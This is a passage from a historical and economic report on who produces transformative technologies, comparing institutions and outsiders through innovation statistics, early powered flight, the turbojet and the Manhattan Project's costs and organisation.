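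A young firm that a professor founded with a federal grant is hard to classify because it is both inside and outside established institutions. No institution directs it, but it would struggle without the professor's training, the grant and often a nearby laboratory. In this report's terms, it is a connected outsider. However such firms are classified, Block and Keller could find only 11 American winners in 2006 without federal funding, and they had doubts about several of those. None of the winners looks like the product of an isolated enclave, though an enclave would be unlikely to have entered a competition for commercial products.

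Block and Keller admitted that the awards also have biases. Organisations nominate themselves, and the juries of engineers like "cool gizmos". New ways of making things rarely win, although they can matter more than new products. Above all, the prize goes to whoever took the last step before sale. A winning product may depend on twenty earlier inventions by other people, so the awards are weak evidence of who had the idea.

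*The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) places the decline of the large firm in a longer history. In the late nineteenth century, American companies mostly bought inventions from independent inventors. The head of American Bell Telephone's patent department wrote in 1885 that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". Between the world wars, large corporations and their laboratories became the main source of American inventions, and the laboratories peaked after 1945. In the 1960s, DuPont's central laboratory published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined.

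The companies then cut back on research. Research, as opposed to development, fell from about 30 per cent of American business R&D spending in 1985 to below 20 per cent in 2015. The number of scientific publications per listed firm fell by about 20 per cent per decade between 1980 and 2006. AT&T separated from Bell Labs in 1996, Xerox spun off PARC in 2002, and DuPont closed its central laboratory in 2016. According to a former research director, IBM played down the invention of the scanning tunnelling microscope to investors because it feared its share price would fall.

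Schumpeter expected large organisations to take over innovation permanently. Arora and colleagues' history supports him for roughly the first half of the twentieth century and contradicts him for the period after about 1980, so the result of a count of inventions depends heavily on the period it covers. Jewkes and his co-authors drew on decades in which independent inventors were still common, and a list restricted to 1945–1975 might well have favoured corporations.

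In the new arrangement, universities do the research, large firms do the development and small firms carry ideas from one to the other. Arora and colleagues are not enthusiastic about it, because they argue that corporate laboratories were better than universities or start-ups at combining many disciplines and aiming them at a practical problem. They also note that American productivity grew fastest when these laboratories flourished, at 2.82 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, against 1.62 per cent from 1970 to 2014. The timing suggests a link, but many other things changed around 1970. Publications are also an imperfect measure of research, because a company that becomes more secretive will publish less even if it does as much research as before. The spending figures stop in 2015, before the recent boom in corporate AI research.

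Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, studied where new technologies originate geographically. They searched patents, job advertisements and companies' conference calls with investors for phrases associated with new technologies, and followed the related jobs across the United States. Two areas, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor, produced 56 per cent of the technologies with the greatest economic impact. These technologies were more geographically concentrated than patents in general. The jobs then spread to the rest of the country, but took around fifty years to disperse fully.

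This fits Hanson's argument that specialists do better near other specialists, and it counts against the remote colony. It can't show whether institutions or connected outsiders were responsible, because the two areas are full of both, and the map shows a start-up in Palo Alto and a laboratory at Stanford as the same dot. The method also finds only technologies that employers advertise for and executives discuss, so it would miss anything a group developed in isolation and kept to itself.

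### What the counts leave out

Nearly all of these data leave out secret work. Armies do not enter new weapons for magazine awards, and the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Block and Keller pointed out that the great bulk of federal research money went to weapons systems, so their sample must omit many innovations that the government paid for. Companies also keep processes secret. The data probably miss more work by institutions than by outsiders, but nobody can say how much more.

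A lot of important work is made public without a patent. An inventor cannot patent a law of nature, so a patent count for radio would omit Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and start with Marconi's equipment. Tim Berners-Lee devised the World Wide Web at CERN, the European physics laboratory, which gave the technology away in 1993. Patent counts are therefore least reliable for the first stage, the idea, and they undercount universities in particular. They also miss tinkerers who can't afford a lawyer or don't care to file.

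The hardest problem is that transformative technologies are very rare. Singh and Fleming's definition yields nearly 26,000 breakthroughs in ten years, and hardly any of them can have changed how a whole economy works. Findings about the top 5 per cent of patents may not apply to the top handful. Enlarging the sample mostly adds ordinary good inventions, while a sample of only transformative ones is too small to support firm conclusions. Suppose historians agreed on twenty transformative technologies and credited ten to outsiders. Even if those twenty were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the outsiders' true share would run from about 27 to 73 per cent.

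The economist Brian Arthur noted in *The structure of invention* (2007) that invention varies so much from one historical case to the next that it seems to have no universal patterns. Some technologies come from a person working alone and others from several groups. This makes it hard to give a single percentage, but there are few enough transformative cases to examine individually, including the failures and the rivals who nearly succeeded first. Powered flight is a good place to start because a well-funded institution and two bicycle makers were working on it at the same time.

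## Powered flight and the jet engine

Samuel Langley tried twice in 1903 to fly a manned aeroplane and failed, although he had seemed better placed than anyone to build one. He was a celebrated astronomer who headed the Smithsonian Institution, the national museum and research body, and he had studied aerodynamics for 17 years. In May 1896 one of his unmanned steam-powered models, with a 14-foot wingspan, had flown about 3,300 feet over the Potomac River. The War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a version that could carry a man. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* (2013) recounts that his crew launched the full-size machine, the Great Aerodrome, from a catapult on a houseboat on 7 October and 8 December 1903. It fell into the river both times, and the second time the pilot, Charles Manly, barely got out alive.

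Nine days later, at Kitty Hawk on the coast of North Carolina, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four powered flights, the longest of 852 feet. The brothers made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, and nobody had given them any money. Their authorised biographer, Fred Kelly, writes in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* that Orville recalled spending less than $1,000 in cash, including train fares. Even if they had paid themselves a mechanic's wage, the total would have been below $2,000. *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017) cites an estimate that Langley spent 70 times as much as the brothers, much of it government money.

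### Why the cheaper project won

Langley made engine power his priority. In experiments with metal plates on a whirling arm, he found that drag fell as speed rose, and he concluded that a wing needs less power the faster it flies. This holds only up to about 50 miles an hour, but he had not tested a wide enough range of speeds to discover this. He didn't know how much power the Great Aerodrome would need, so he sought as much as possible. Manly eventually gave him an engine of more than 50 horsepower, about four times what the Wrights had. Tom Crouch, a curator at the Smithsonian's air museum, called it the best aeronautical engine in the world but said it was mounted in "an airplane that was never going to fly".

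The main problem was the structure. Langley treated the Great Aerodrome as an enlarged copy of his successful model, with a wingspan of about 50 feet instead of 14, an increase of 3.6 times. If every part grows in proportion, the weight rises with the cube of that number, to about 46 times, but the cross-section of a wing spar rises only with the square, to about 13 times. The stress in the spar is therefore roughly 3.6 times what it was in the model. Crouch compared the Aerodrome's actual spar to a broom handle.

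The Wrights started from a different problem, which was control. According to The Henry Ford, an American museum, they thought that earlier glider pilots had more or less mastered wings and that the new car industry could supply an engine. An aircraft can pitch its nose up or down, roll to one side, or yaw left or right, and a pilot who can't correct all three will eventually crash. Most designers gave this little thought or hoped to build a machine that would steady itself. In 1899 the brothers tested a way to control roll by twisting the wings of a kite five feet across.

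The Wright brothers' gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced far less lift than they had calculated from published tables. On the way home from the 1901 trials, Wilbur told his brother that nobody would fly for fifty years. That autumn they built three instruments to measure lift, and with the third, a small wind tunnel, they tested about fifty wing shapes in three weeks. (The FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness* gives the number as 38.) They used the results to design their 1902 glider, in which they made between 700 and 1,000 glides. They then used the tunnel again to design propellers.

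*The Invention of the Airplane* (Bradshaw and Lienert, 1991) argues that this way of working was the most important reason for the brothers' success. Inventors built and tested at least 100 designs between 1799 and 1909, and most of them tested complete aircraft. Of 39 craft that people other than the Wrights tested in the field up to 1906, only four flew further than 300 feet. A builder whose glider comes down after 80 feet can't tell whether the wing, the tail or the wind was the cause, but in a wind tunnel he can test one factor at a time.

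Testing parts separately also leaves far fewer things to test. Bradshaw and Lienert multiplied the choices that early designers made about the number, shape and position of the wings and tail, and got 12,960,000 possible gliders. If there were, for example, fifty candidates each for the wing, the propeller and the control system, there would be 125,000 possible aircraft (50 × 50 × 50) but only 150 parts to test.

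This works only as far as the parts don't affect one another, and in an aircraft they do. In 1902 the Wrights found that twisting the wings could send the glider into a dangerous sideways slide, because the tail was fixed. Orville proposed a movable rudder, and Wilbur proposed linking it to the wing control. They could hardly have found this fault in a wind tunnel, so Bradshaw and Lienert probably underrate the glides. These were also cheap, at less than $1.50 each even if everything the brothers spent is charged to the 1902 season. Langley's grant paid for two launches, or $25,000 each, although it also bought an engine.

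Chan and colleagues' patent data suggest that a team of specialists would do best with an invention that divides so well into parts. The Wrights got much of the same benefit with two people by working on the parts one at a time. This approach is practical when each part takes weeks to test, but much less so when it takes years.

Many of the inventors who failed were also short of money, so having little of it did not alone make the Wrights careful. Independence from institutions does not explain their success either. Hiram Maxim, who had invented a machine gun, worked independently and made much the same mistake as Langley. He spent £20,000 of his own money on a four-ton steam-powered aircraft. On its first test, in 1894, it rose two feet, broke a guard rail and never ran again.

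Langley could test designs cheaply with small models, and he built about 100 of them. But a model carries no pilot and can fly well without any means of control, so he learned little from his success in 1896 about control, which the Wrights considered the central problem. The Smithsonian's resources may also have hurt him by allowing him to divide the work. Langley drew the plans, workmen built from them, and Manly did the flying, while the Wrights did all three jobs themselves and learned about each fault at first hand.

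Langley's supporters blamed the catapult for both crashes. Even if they were right, Langley would have needed another expensive launch to find out. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting a patent suit by the Wrights, made a few short hops in a heavily rebuilt Great Aerodrome, and the Smithsonian displayed it as the first aircraft capable of flight. The museum did not fully withdraw the claim until 1942.

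### What the brothers took from others

The idea of the aeroplane dates from 1799, when George Cayley, an English landowner, separated the problem of lift from that of propulsion, which birds solve together by flapping. *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (2020) points out that by 1900 inventors had patented dozens of powered aircraft, including seaplanes and bombers, although nobody had flown one. Two airlines had also been founded, at least on paper.

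On 30 May 1899 Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian to ask what he should read about flight, assuring the staff that he was "not a crank", according to The Henry Ford's *First Page of a Letter From Wilbur Wright to the Smithsonian Institution*. They sent him four free pamphlets and a list of books, and he sent back a dollar for a book by Langley, the Smithsonian's head. So the Smithsonian helped the Wright brothers build an aeroplane, though it failed to build one itself. Crouch says that Langley's models, and his belief, as an eminent man, that people could fly, persuaded the brothers that the problem was worth taking up.

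The reading list also included a survey of flying machines by Octave Chanute, a railway engineer in Chicago who corresponded with experimenters in America and Europe. Wilbur wrote to him in May 1900. Chanute replied within days, recommending more reading and agreeing that there would be no profit in such work for a long while (*Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, 1900). He became the brothers' adviser and visited their camp. According to Mississippi State University's *Starting at the Top*, the Wrights based their gliders on a sturdy biplane that Chanute had developed with Augustus Herring, and took their first lift figures from the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal.

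Chanute's letters brought in other outsiders too. One correspondent, George Spratt, complained to him that "in complete isolation from others interested, I am ignorant of the advances made". According to the Library of Congress, Chanute suggested that Spratt help the Wrights, and Spratt joined them at Kitty Hawk in the summer of 1901. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) compares the whole field to open-source software, because experimenters copied each other's designs and treated patents more like publications than property.

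The Wrights were connected outsiders. Nobody directed them, but they read Lilienthal and wrote to Chanute. Otherwise they would have had to repeat decades of work, some of it fatal. They went to remote Kitty Hawk for wind, sand and some privacy, but even there they used readings from the local weather station.

### Selling it to the Army

In 1904 the Wrights made 105 flights over a cow pasture near Dayton, two of them lasting five minutes. In January 1905 they offered the US government either machines or all their knowledge. Their letter reached the Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which replied that it could not pay for experiments, though the Wrights had not asked it to, and that their machine had apparently not reached "the stage of practical operation". Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers* prints the correspondence and suggests that the board used stock paragraphs kept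 for cranks.

The brothers tried again that October, after Wilbur had flown 24 miles. The board answered that it did not care to set any requirements until somebody produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane* (2004) explains that the board was particularly wary of believing an outsider because it had paid for Langley's failed aircraft and Congress was inquiring into the crash.

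But almost nobody else believed the Wrights either. A tram line and a public road ran beside the pasture, and passengers went to the *Dayton Daily News* to ask why it had printed nothing. "We just didn't believe it," its former city editor told Kelly. The board's policy was also less foolish than it looks. When the Army finally invited bids for an aircraft, more than 40 came in, most of them from quacks. An official who rejects every such letter unread will nearly always be right, but will also reject the rare sound proposal, such as the Wrights'.

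The British were more curious. Lieutenant Colonel John Capper visited Dayton in October 1904 at his government's request and asked for a proposal. The War Office wanted to see a flight before it signed a contract, but the brothers wanted a contract before they showed anyone how the machine worked. Kenneth Arrow described this problem in the same 1962 paper that contains the replacement effect. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. In December 1906 the British decided not to buy. The Wrights also negotiated with France, Germany and Russia, and did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908.

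Personal connections ended the deadlock in Washington. A congressman whose brother-in-law was president of the Aero Club of America sent papers about the Wrights to President Theodore Roosevelt. Frank Lahm, a young lieutenant, wrote to the Army's chief signal officer that he would be dismayed if another country bought the machine first. The chief preferred airships, and thought that an aeroplane's crew, even after considerable practice, could not drop a bomb within half a mile of its target. Nevertheless, in December 1907 the Army published a specification, based on what Wilbur had told it, for a machine that could carry two people, fly at 40 miles an hour and stay in the air for one hour. The Wrights, who had earlier asked for $100,000, bid $25,000.

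Fear of rivals had done little to hurry generals who doubted that the machine could fly. Public flights then settled that question. In August 1908 Wilbur astonished French aviators with tight banked turns. In September Orville broke the endurance record near Washington, but a week later a propeller split and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died in the crash. The Army gave the brothers another year. On 2 August 1909, more than five and a half years after Kitty Hawk, it accepted the aircraft, with a $5,000 bonus for speed.

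### Armies and the aircraft industry

Meyer (2025), in *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918*, followed about 14,000 patents as aeronautics changed from a hobby to an industry. The number of newcomers rose very steeply in 1907 and 1908, and annual patent applications more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910. Most of the newcomers of 1908 to 1910 then disappeared from the record. Exhibitions brought in some money, but passenger traffic was minimal and military contracts were small. The US Army owned about 30 aeroplanes in total between 1909 and the summer of 1914.

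During the First World War, Britain, France and Germany each built roughly 50,000 aircraft, more than any private customer would have bought. The share of new aeronautical patents owned by companies rose from about 10 per cent on the eve of the war to about 25 per cent during it. In the United States, where the Wrights and their successors had been suing competitors for years, the government pressed the large manufacturers into pooling their patents in 1917.

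States paid for this expansion, but many of the manufacturers, including Sopwith and Fokker, were companies that enthusiasts had founded only a few years earlier. Military orders turned them into established firms. The inventors lost their lead. Wilbur had estimated it at about five years, and by July 1909 Louis Blériot had flown across the English Channel. When American squadrons reached the front in 1918, they flew mostly French and British designs.

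### How a turbojet works

The jet engine offers a second test in the same field, at a time when every large air force had engineers, laboratories and suppliers of its own. A turbojet draws in air at the front, and a fan-like compressor squeezes it. Fuel burns continuously in the compressed air. The hot gas rushes out through a turbine, a wheel of blades that it turns as wind turns a windmill, and the turbine drives the compressor through a shaft. The gas still has energy left when it leaves at the back, and pushing it backwards pushes the aircraft forwards:

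thrust = air per second × (exhaust speed − flying speed)

An engine in an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second takes in 20 kilograms of air a second and expels it at 450 metres per second. Its thrust is 20 × (450 − 200), or 5,000 newtons, which is about enough to hold up half a tonne.

The difficulty is that the compressor uses much of the turbine's work. For example, a perfect turbine might deliver 200 units of work and a perfect compressor might need 100. Real parts waste some work, so the turbine delivers less and the compressor needs more.

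| Efficiency of each part | Turbine delivers | Compressor needs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 167 | −47 |
| 70% | 140 | 143 | −3 |
| 80% | 160 | 125 | 35 |
| 90% | 180 | 111 | 69 |

With these invented but fairly realistic proportions, an engine with parts that are 70 per cent efficient can't keep itself running, while one at 80 per cent has a useful surplus of power. The experts who dismissed gas turbines in the early 1920s had good reasons, given the compressors then available. They also tended to judge jets at the speeds aircraft then flew. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards calculated that a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a piston engine driving a propeller at 250 miles an hour. But propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and piston engines lose power in thin air, so the comparison changes for much faster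 aircraft at high altitude.

Firms that made piston engines had little reason to dwell on that. Their customers wanted better piston engines, and advances in fuels and superchargers kept improving them. Their engineers knew pistons and valves, while compressors and turbines were made by companies that equipped power stations. A jet would also have made their existing products worthless, so the replacement effect gave them a motive to stay away, but a firm that believed the experts didn't need that motive. The historian Edward Constant argued in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) that the jet's inventors were responding to a limit on propeller aircraft that aerodynamic theory predicted, at a time when those aircraft were still improving every year.

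### Whittle and von Ohain

Frank Whittle was a 22-year-old officer in the Royal Air Force (RAF) when he filed his patent for a turbojet in January 1930. The Air Ministry had already turned the idea down. Its assessors included A. A. Griffith, a government scientist who had worked on gas turbines but wanted them to drive propellers. The ministry did not keep the patent secret, so anyone could read it after publication, including engineers in Germany. In 1935 Whittle let the patent lapse because he could not spare the £5 renewal fee and the ministry would not pay it.

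Two former RAF officers then found Whittle an investment bank, and together they set up Power Jets in 1936. The bank put in £2,000 at first, with an option to add £18,000. The initial £2,000 was about ten times what the Wrights had spent to fly, but it did not pay for a flightworthy engine. British Thomson-Houston, a maker of steam turbines, built the company's first engine, which ran on a test stand in April 1937.

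Whittle wanted to test the compressor, combustion chamber and turbine separately, as the Wrights had tested wings and propellers. But driving the compressor alone took a motor of thousands of horsepower, and he could not afford the equipment. Apart from some combustion trials, he had to build and test a complete engine. On early runs it sometimes sped up uncontrollably, and the people around it ran for cover. Money for a flying engine came in the summer of 1939, when a senior Air Ministry scientist watched a successful run and changed his mind. The first British jet aircraft, the Gloster E.28/39, flew in May 1941.

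Hans von Ohain started work on a jet engine later than Whittle, but his engine flew first. He was a physicist at the University of Göttingen, apparently unaware of Whittle's work, and in the mid-1930s he paid a car mechanic, Max Hahn, about 1,000 marks to build a model engine. It did not run by itself because much of the fuel burned in the wrong place. His professor recommended him to Ernst Heinkel, who built aircraft rather than engines and was obsessed with speed. Heinkel hired von Ohain and Hahn in 1936. Their first demonstration engine burned hydrogen, which ignites so readily that they could test the rest of the design before solving the problem of burning liquid fuel. A later engine powered the Heinkel He 178 on 27 August 1939, on the first flight by a turbojet aircraft.

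Neither inventor worked in the engine industry, but neither was as independent as the Wrights. The RAF trained Whittle, sent him to Cambridge to study engineering and paid his salary while he worked for Power Jets. It is hard to say whether he was a connected outsider or an employee whose superiors mostly left him alone. Von Ohain became an employee before he had an engine that ran, and at Heinkel he led something close to a protected unit. The main difference from 1903 was the cost of a test. The Wrights could run one for a dollar or two and needed no patron until they wanted to sell. A jet engine cost thousands of pounds before its builder learned much from it, so Whittle and von Ohain had to persuade a rich backer while they had very little to show.

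States and big firms, including those that had stayed away at first, again handled large-scale production. The German Air Ministry pressed Junkers and BMW to develop jet engines, and Junkers engines powered the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter. In Britain, Rolls-Royce took over production of Whittle's engine in 1943, and the government nationalised Power Jets the following year. The US government gave the design to General Electric, which made turbines. Wright Aeronautical, which descended from the Wright brothers' company, was by then a major maker of piston engines, but it never became a leading maker of jets.

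### The inventors who failed

These stories make outsiders seem more successful than they were because people remember the ones who succeeded. Lilienthal and the English engineer Percy Pilcher died in glider crashes, and others gave up, as American Heritage notes. Maxime Guillaume patented a turbojet in France in 1921, nine years before Whittle, but apparently nobody built it. If only four of 39 early aircraft got past 300 feet, a private inventor who set out to fly around 1900 was very likely to fail.

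The failures of institutions also don't prove much, because there were so few attempts. Besides Langley's project, there was a French programme to build bombers in the 1890s, which failed despite full government funding. If each project had a 30 per cent chance of success, which would have been excellent odds by the standards of the time, the chance of both failing would still have been about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The history of flight is therefore compatible with the view that a well-funded project has better odds than any one amateur, and that amateurs won because there were many more of them and each could try many times.

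Whittle and von Ohain probably brought the jet forward by a few years at most, because several insiders were close behind them. Griffith had published a theory of better compressor blades in 1926, while working in a government laboratory. Herbert Wagner began work on aircraft gas turbines at Junkers in 1936, the year Heinkel hired von Ohain, and Helmut Schelp reached similar conclusions at the German Air Ministry soon afterwards. The Wrights may have made a larger difference, since nobody came near their results until details of their machine were published in 1906. But the people who flew next, in France, were mostly private enthusiasts too, so without the Wrights another outsider would probably have flown first.

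## The atomic bomb and wartime research

The builders of the atomic bomb had to spend well over a billion dollars before they had anything to test, whereas Whittle needed thousands of pounds to get his engine to that stage. But the idea behind the bomb, a nuclear chain reaction, cost almost nothing. Leo Szilard first thought of it while he was unemployed and living in a London hotel.

### Who had the idea

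Leo Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who left Germany in 1933, soon after Hitler came to power. That September he read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard thought of a way it might work. The year before, James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, which has no electric charge and so can enter an atom's nucleus more easily than a charged particle can. If a nucleus broke up when a neutron hit it and released two more neutrons, each of those could break up another nucleus. After ten steps of this chain reaction about a thousand nuclei would be breaking up, and after thirty steps about a billion. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he knew of no element that behaved this way, and his searches for one failed.

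Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, accidentally found the right element for Szilard's chain reaction, uranium. In December 1938 they fired neutrons at uranium, expecting to produce elements of similar weight, but detected barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Hahn wrote about this puzzling result to Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with him for thirty years and had fled to Sweden that summer because the Nazis classed her as Jewish. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch, who worked in Copenhagen, realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and they calculated how much energy this would release. Within months, physicists in Paris and New York found that the split also released spare neutrons, which the chain reaction required.

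Hahn, Strassmann, Meitner and Frisch all had posts at research institutes, so on the definition used here, most of the idea came from established institutions. But no institution had asked for a bomb, or even for fission. Szilard was a connected outsider who had no employer in 1933 but drew on Chadwick's discovery and needed other people's laboratories to test his ideas.

Most physicists who considered a bomb in 1939 thought it would take tonnes of uranium, far too much for an aircraft to carry. Early in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made of pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would need much less. Their memorandum was the first technical description of nuclear weapons to reach senior officials in Britain or America, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025). It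 also covered the strategic and ethical consequences.

The Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls* recounts that Peierls typed the Frisch–Peierls memorandum himself because he and Otto Frisch did not want to trust a secretary with it. They were unsure whom to give it to, and chose Mark Oliphant, the head of their department, who passed it to Henry Tizard, a senior government adviser on science. Britain's existing committee on atomic energy was about to disband, but the government reconstituted it as the MAUD Committee and told it to find out whether a bomb was possible.

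Frisch had time for the problem partly because he was an outsider in wartime Britain. Other physicists in Birmingham were developing radar, and security rules kept him off that work. The authorities classed both authors as enemy aliens and at first would not tell them what the committee was doing with their idea.

### From $6,000 to nearly $2 billion

In the United States, too, refugees did most of the early lobbying. The physicist Henry Smyth explained in the government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, that American-born nuclear physicists were so unaccustomed to military uses of their science that they hardly realised what needed to be done. In March 1939 Enrico Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy a few months earlier, met representatives of the Navy, who expressed interest and asked him to keep them informed. Szilard and Eugene Wigner then enlisted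 Albert Einstein, and that autumn the economist Alexander Sachs took a letter from him to President Roosevelt, who appointed a committee.

In February 1940 the Army and Navy gave the committee $6,000 for materials. The first proper research contract, with Columbia University, was for $40,000 and began that November. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects for a total of about $300,000. The radar laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million dollars by then. *Early Government Support* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) lists isolationism and the small likelihood of success among the reasons for the delay. The low odds were a reasonable objection, since no one in Washington yet had a convincing estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need.

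The MAUD Committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the report's influence to its authors' standing with Roosevelt, with Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's new research agency, and with Bush's deputy, James Conant. The museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) reproduces a statement in which Conant admitted that he had argued for shelving the uranium work until after the war. He now thought that the United States had to make the weapon first, and that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got".

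Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 and got permission to move as fast as possible, though not yet to build factories. A month later, an American review committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million. By the end of 1945, the three separation plants had cost about $1 billion. By the spring of 1942, the project had "plenty of money, but too little time", according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

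The fear of a German bomb drove much of this. German chemists had discovered fission, and American officials had known since the spring of 1940 that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. But the refugees had been warning about Germany since 1939 and had received little money. The fear began to have an effect after scientists whom Roosevelt's advisers trusted said that a bomb would work. This fits the earlier argument that rivalry speeds up a technology only once people believe in it. The attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 also helped, though Bush had won Roosevelt over two months earlier.

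### Where the money went

The Army took charge of the work in the summer of 1942 and named it after an office in Manhattan. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending up to the end of 1945:

| Site or purpose | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (separating uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (making plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
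| Special materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (designing the bomb) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants (a back-up for the reactors) | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

(The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* gives $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but the project's monthly accounts reach that figure only in December 1946.)

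The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that about 80 per cent of the money went on the plants that made the uranium-235 and plutonium for the bombs. He describes the project as more industrial production than scientific research. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, made much the same point to Congress in 1945, testifying that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

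Employment followed the same pattern. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) reports that the project had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944, of whom at most a couple of thousand belonged to Los Alamos and its related sites. Because turnover was high (a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford left in an average month), he estimates that about half a million people worked on the bombs in total, though some may have been counted twice because they were rehired. Monthly accounts posted below the article by a reader, Stan Norris, show that the project spent $111 million in August 1944, about 370 times the total the government had approved for uranium research up to November 1941.

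Fissile material is expensive because of the physics of uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two react in the same way, so they cannot easily be separated by chemistry. They also differ in weight by only about 1 per cent, so each step of a process that sorts them by weight separates them very little, and a plant has to repeat the step many times. Plutonium avoids that problem, but hardly any exists in nature. Hanford had to produce it in reactors and extract it from intensely radioactive fuel by remote control.

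A bomb project therefore needs a minimum amount of plant and material, below which it produces no weapon. A builder with half the necessary separation steps gets only slightly enriched uranium, which won't explode. The Wrights, by contrast, learned something useful from a small glider and more from a better one. Physicists could do some cheap experiments on chain reactions, and in December 1942 Fermi's group at the University of Chicago ran the first reactor. The reactor showed that a chain reaction was possible but did not give them material for a bomb.

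The Americans spent more than the minimum because they didn't know which method would succeed and paid for several at once. The British had recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed both plutonium and the electromagnetic process. The Americans built plants for all three. The Hiroshima bomb contained uranium that had passed through the electromagnetic plant, and the Nagasaki bomb contained plutonium, so both of the methods the British had dismissed were used. If each method had an independent, even chance of working in time, backing one would have given the project a 50% chance of success, and backing three would have given it an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875). In aviation, dozens of private inventors had spread the risk by trying different designs, but here a single government had to pay for all the attempts.

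Someone with perfect foresight could have built only Hanford and skipped Oak Ridge, but Hanford, Los Alamos, the other research and the special materials still cost a total of about $640 million, nearly 13,000 times Langley's grant from the War Department. A private group would also have needed a great deal of power and a large supply of ore, which the Americans were negotiating to get from the owners of a mine in the Belgian Congo. The project used roughly 0.9 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States, a figure Wellerstein takes from the physicist Cameron Reed. No one could have hidden such an operation from a government that was looking for it.

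Large companies had the engineers and did much of the work as contractors. DuPont built Hanford, for example, and Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant. But no company could have justified the expense to its shareholders, since the only possible customer was a government and the product might not work. The US government could easily afford the project, which cost less than 1 per cent of American spending on the war and less than a third of what was spent on tanks.

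Los Alamos itself was a protected unit. Its scientists argued freely and organised themselves more like a university than an army base, but the Army paid them, guarded them and supplied their plutonium. They gave the first full demonstration of the bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and the Army Air Forces dropped the first bomb on a city three weeks later. Aircraft took more than a decade to move from the second stage to the third, but the two stages almost coincided for the bomb because the factories that supplied material for the first one could go on to supply more.

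### Germany's programme

Historians usually put German wartime spending on uranium research at about 8 million marks, or roughly $2 million at four marks to the dollar, which is about a thousandth of what the Americans spent. Early in 1942 the German Army concluded that nuclear fission would not affect the outcome of the war and gave up control of the research. That June, Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist in the programme, briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, but asked for only modest funds. The scientists continued to work on a reactor, using heavy water from a Norwegian plant that saboteurs and bombers repeatedly attacked.

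People have argued since 1945 about whether Heisenberg misunderstood the physics or deliberately held back. Wellerstein thinks this matters much less than the fact that Germany never came near an industrial programme. The German scientists were wrong about several things and behind on others, but their understanding was not too far from the Americans'. Even with correct calculations, Germany would still have lacked uranium enrichment plants like those at Oak Ridge.

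Germany could afford a large project. The historian Michael Neufeld estimated that its army spent about 2 billion marks on rockets, mainly the V-2. That was perhaps a quarter of the cost of the Manhattan Project, from a smaller economy. The V-2 was a remarkable machine, but it carried about a tonne of explosive and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. A state with money and engineers may still back a technology that does not win its war. The German government had also driven out many of the people who might have advised it differently. Frisch and Szilard left in 1933 and Meitner in 1938. The Berlin-born Peierls was on a fellowship in Cambridge when Hitler took power, and stayed in Britain.

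American officials were racing against Germany, which had largely dropped out. They had no way of knowing this at the time, and their fear affected the budget just as a real German bomb project would have.

### The Nth Country Experiment

A later American study examined the difficulty of designing a bomb separately from that of making the material. By the end of 1964, four countries besides the United States had tested nuclear weapons, and officials wondered which would be the next, or "Nth", country. That May, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California had begun an experiment to see whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible design without access to secrets. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) names the physicists as D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden, who had recently finished their doctorates and had little or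 no experience of nuclear physics.

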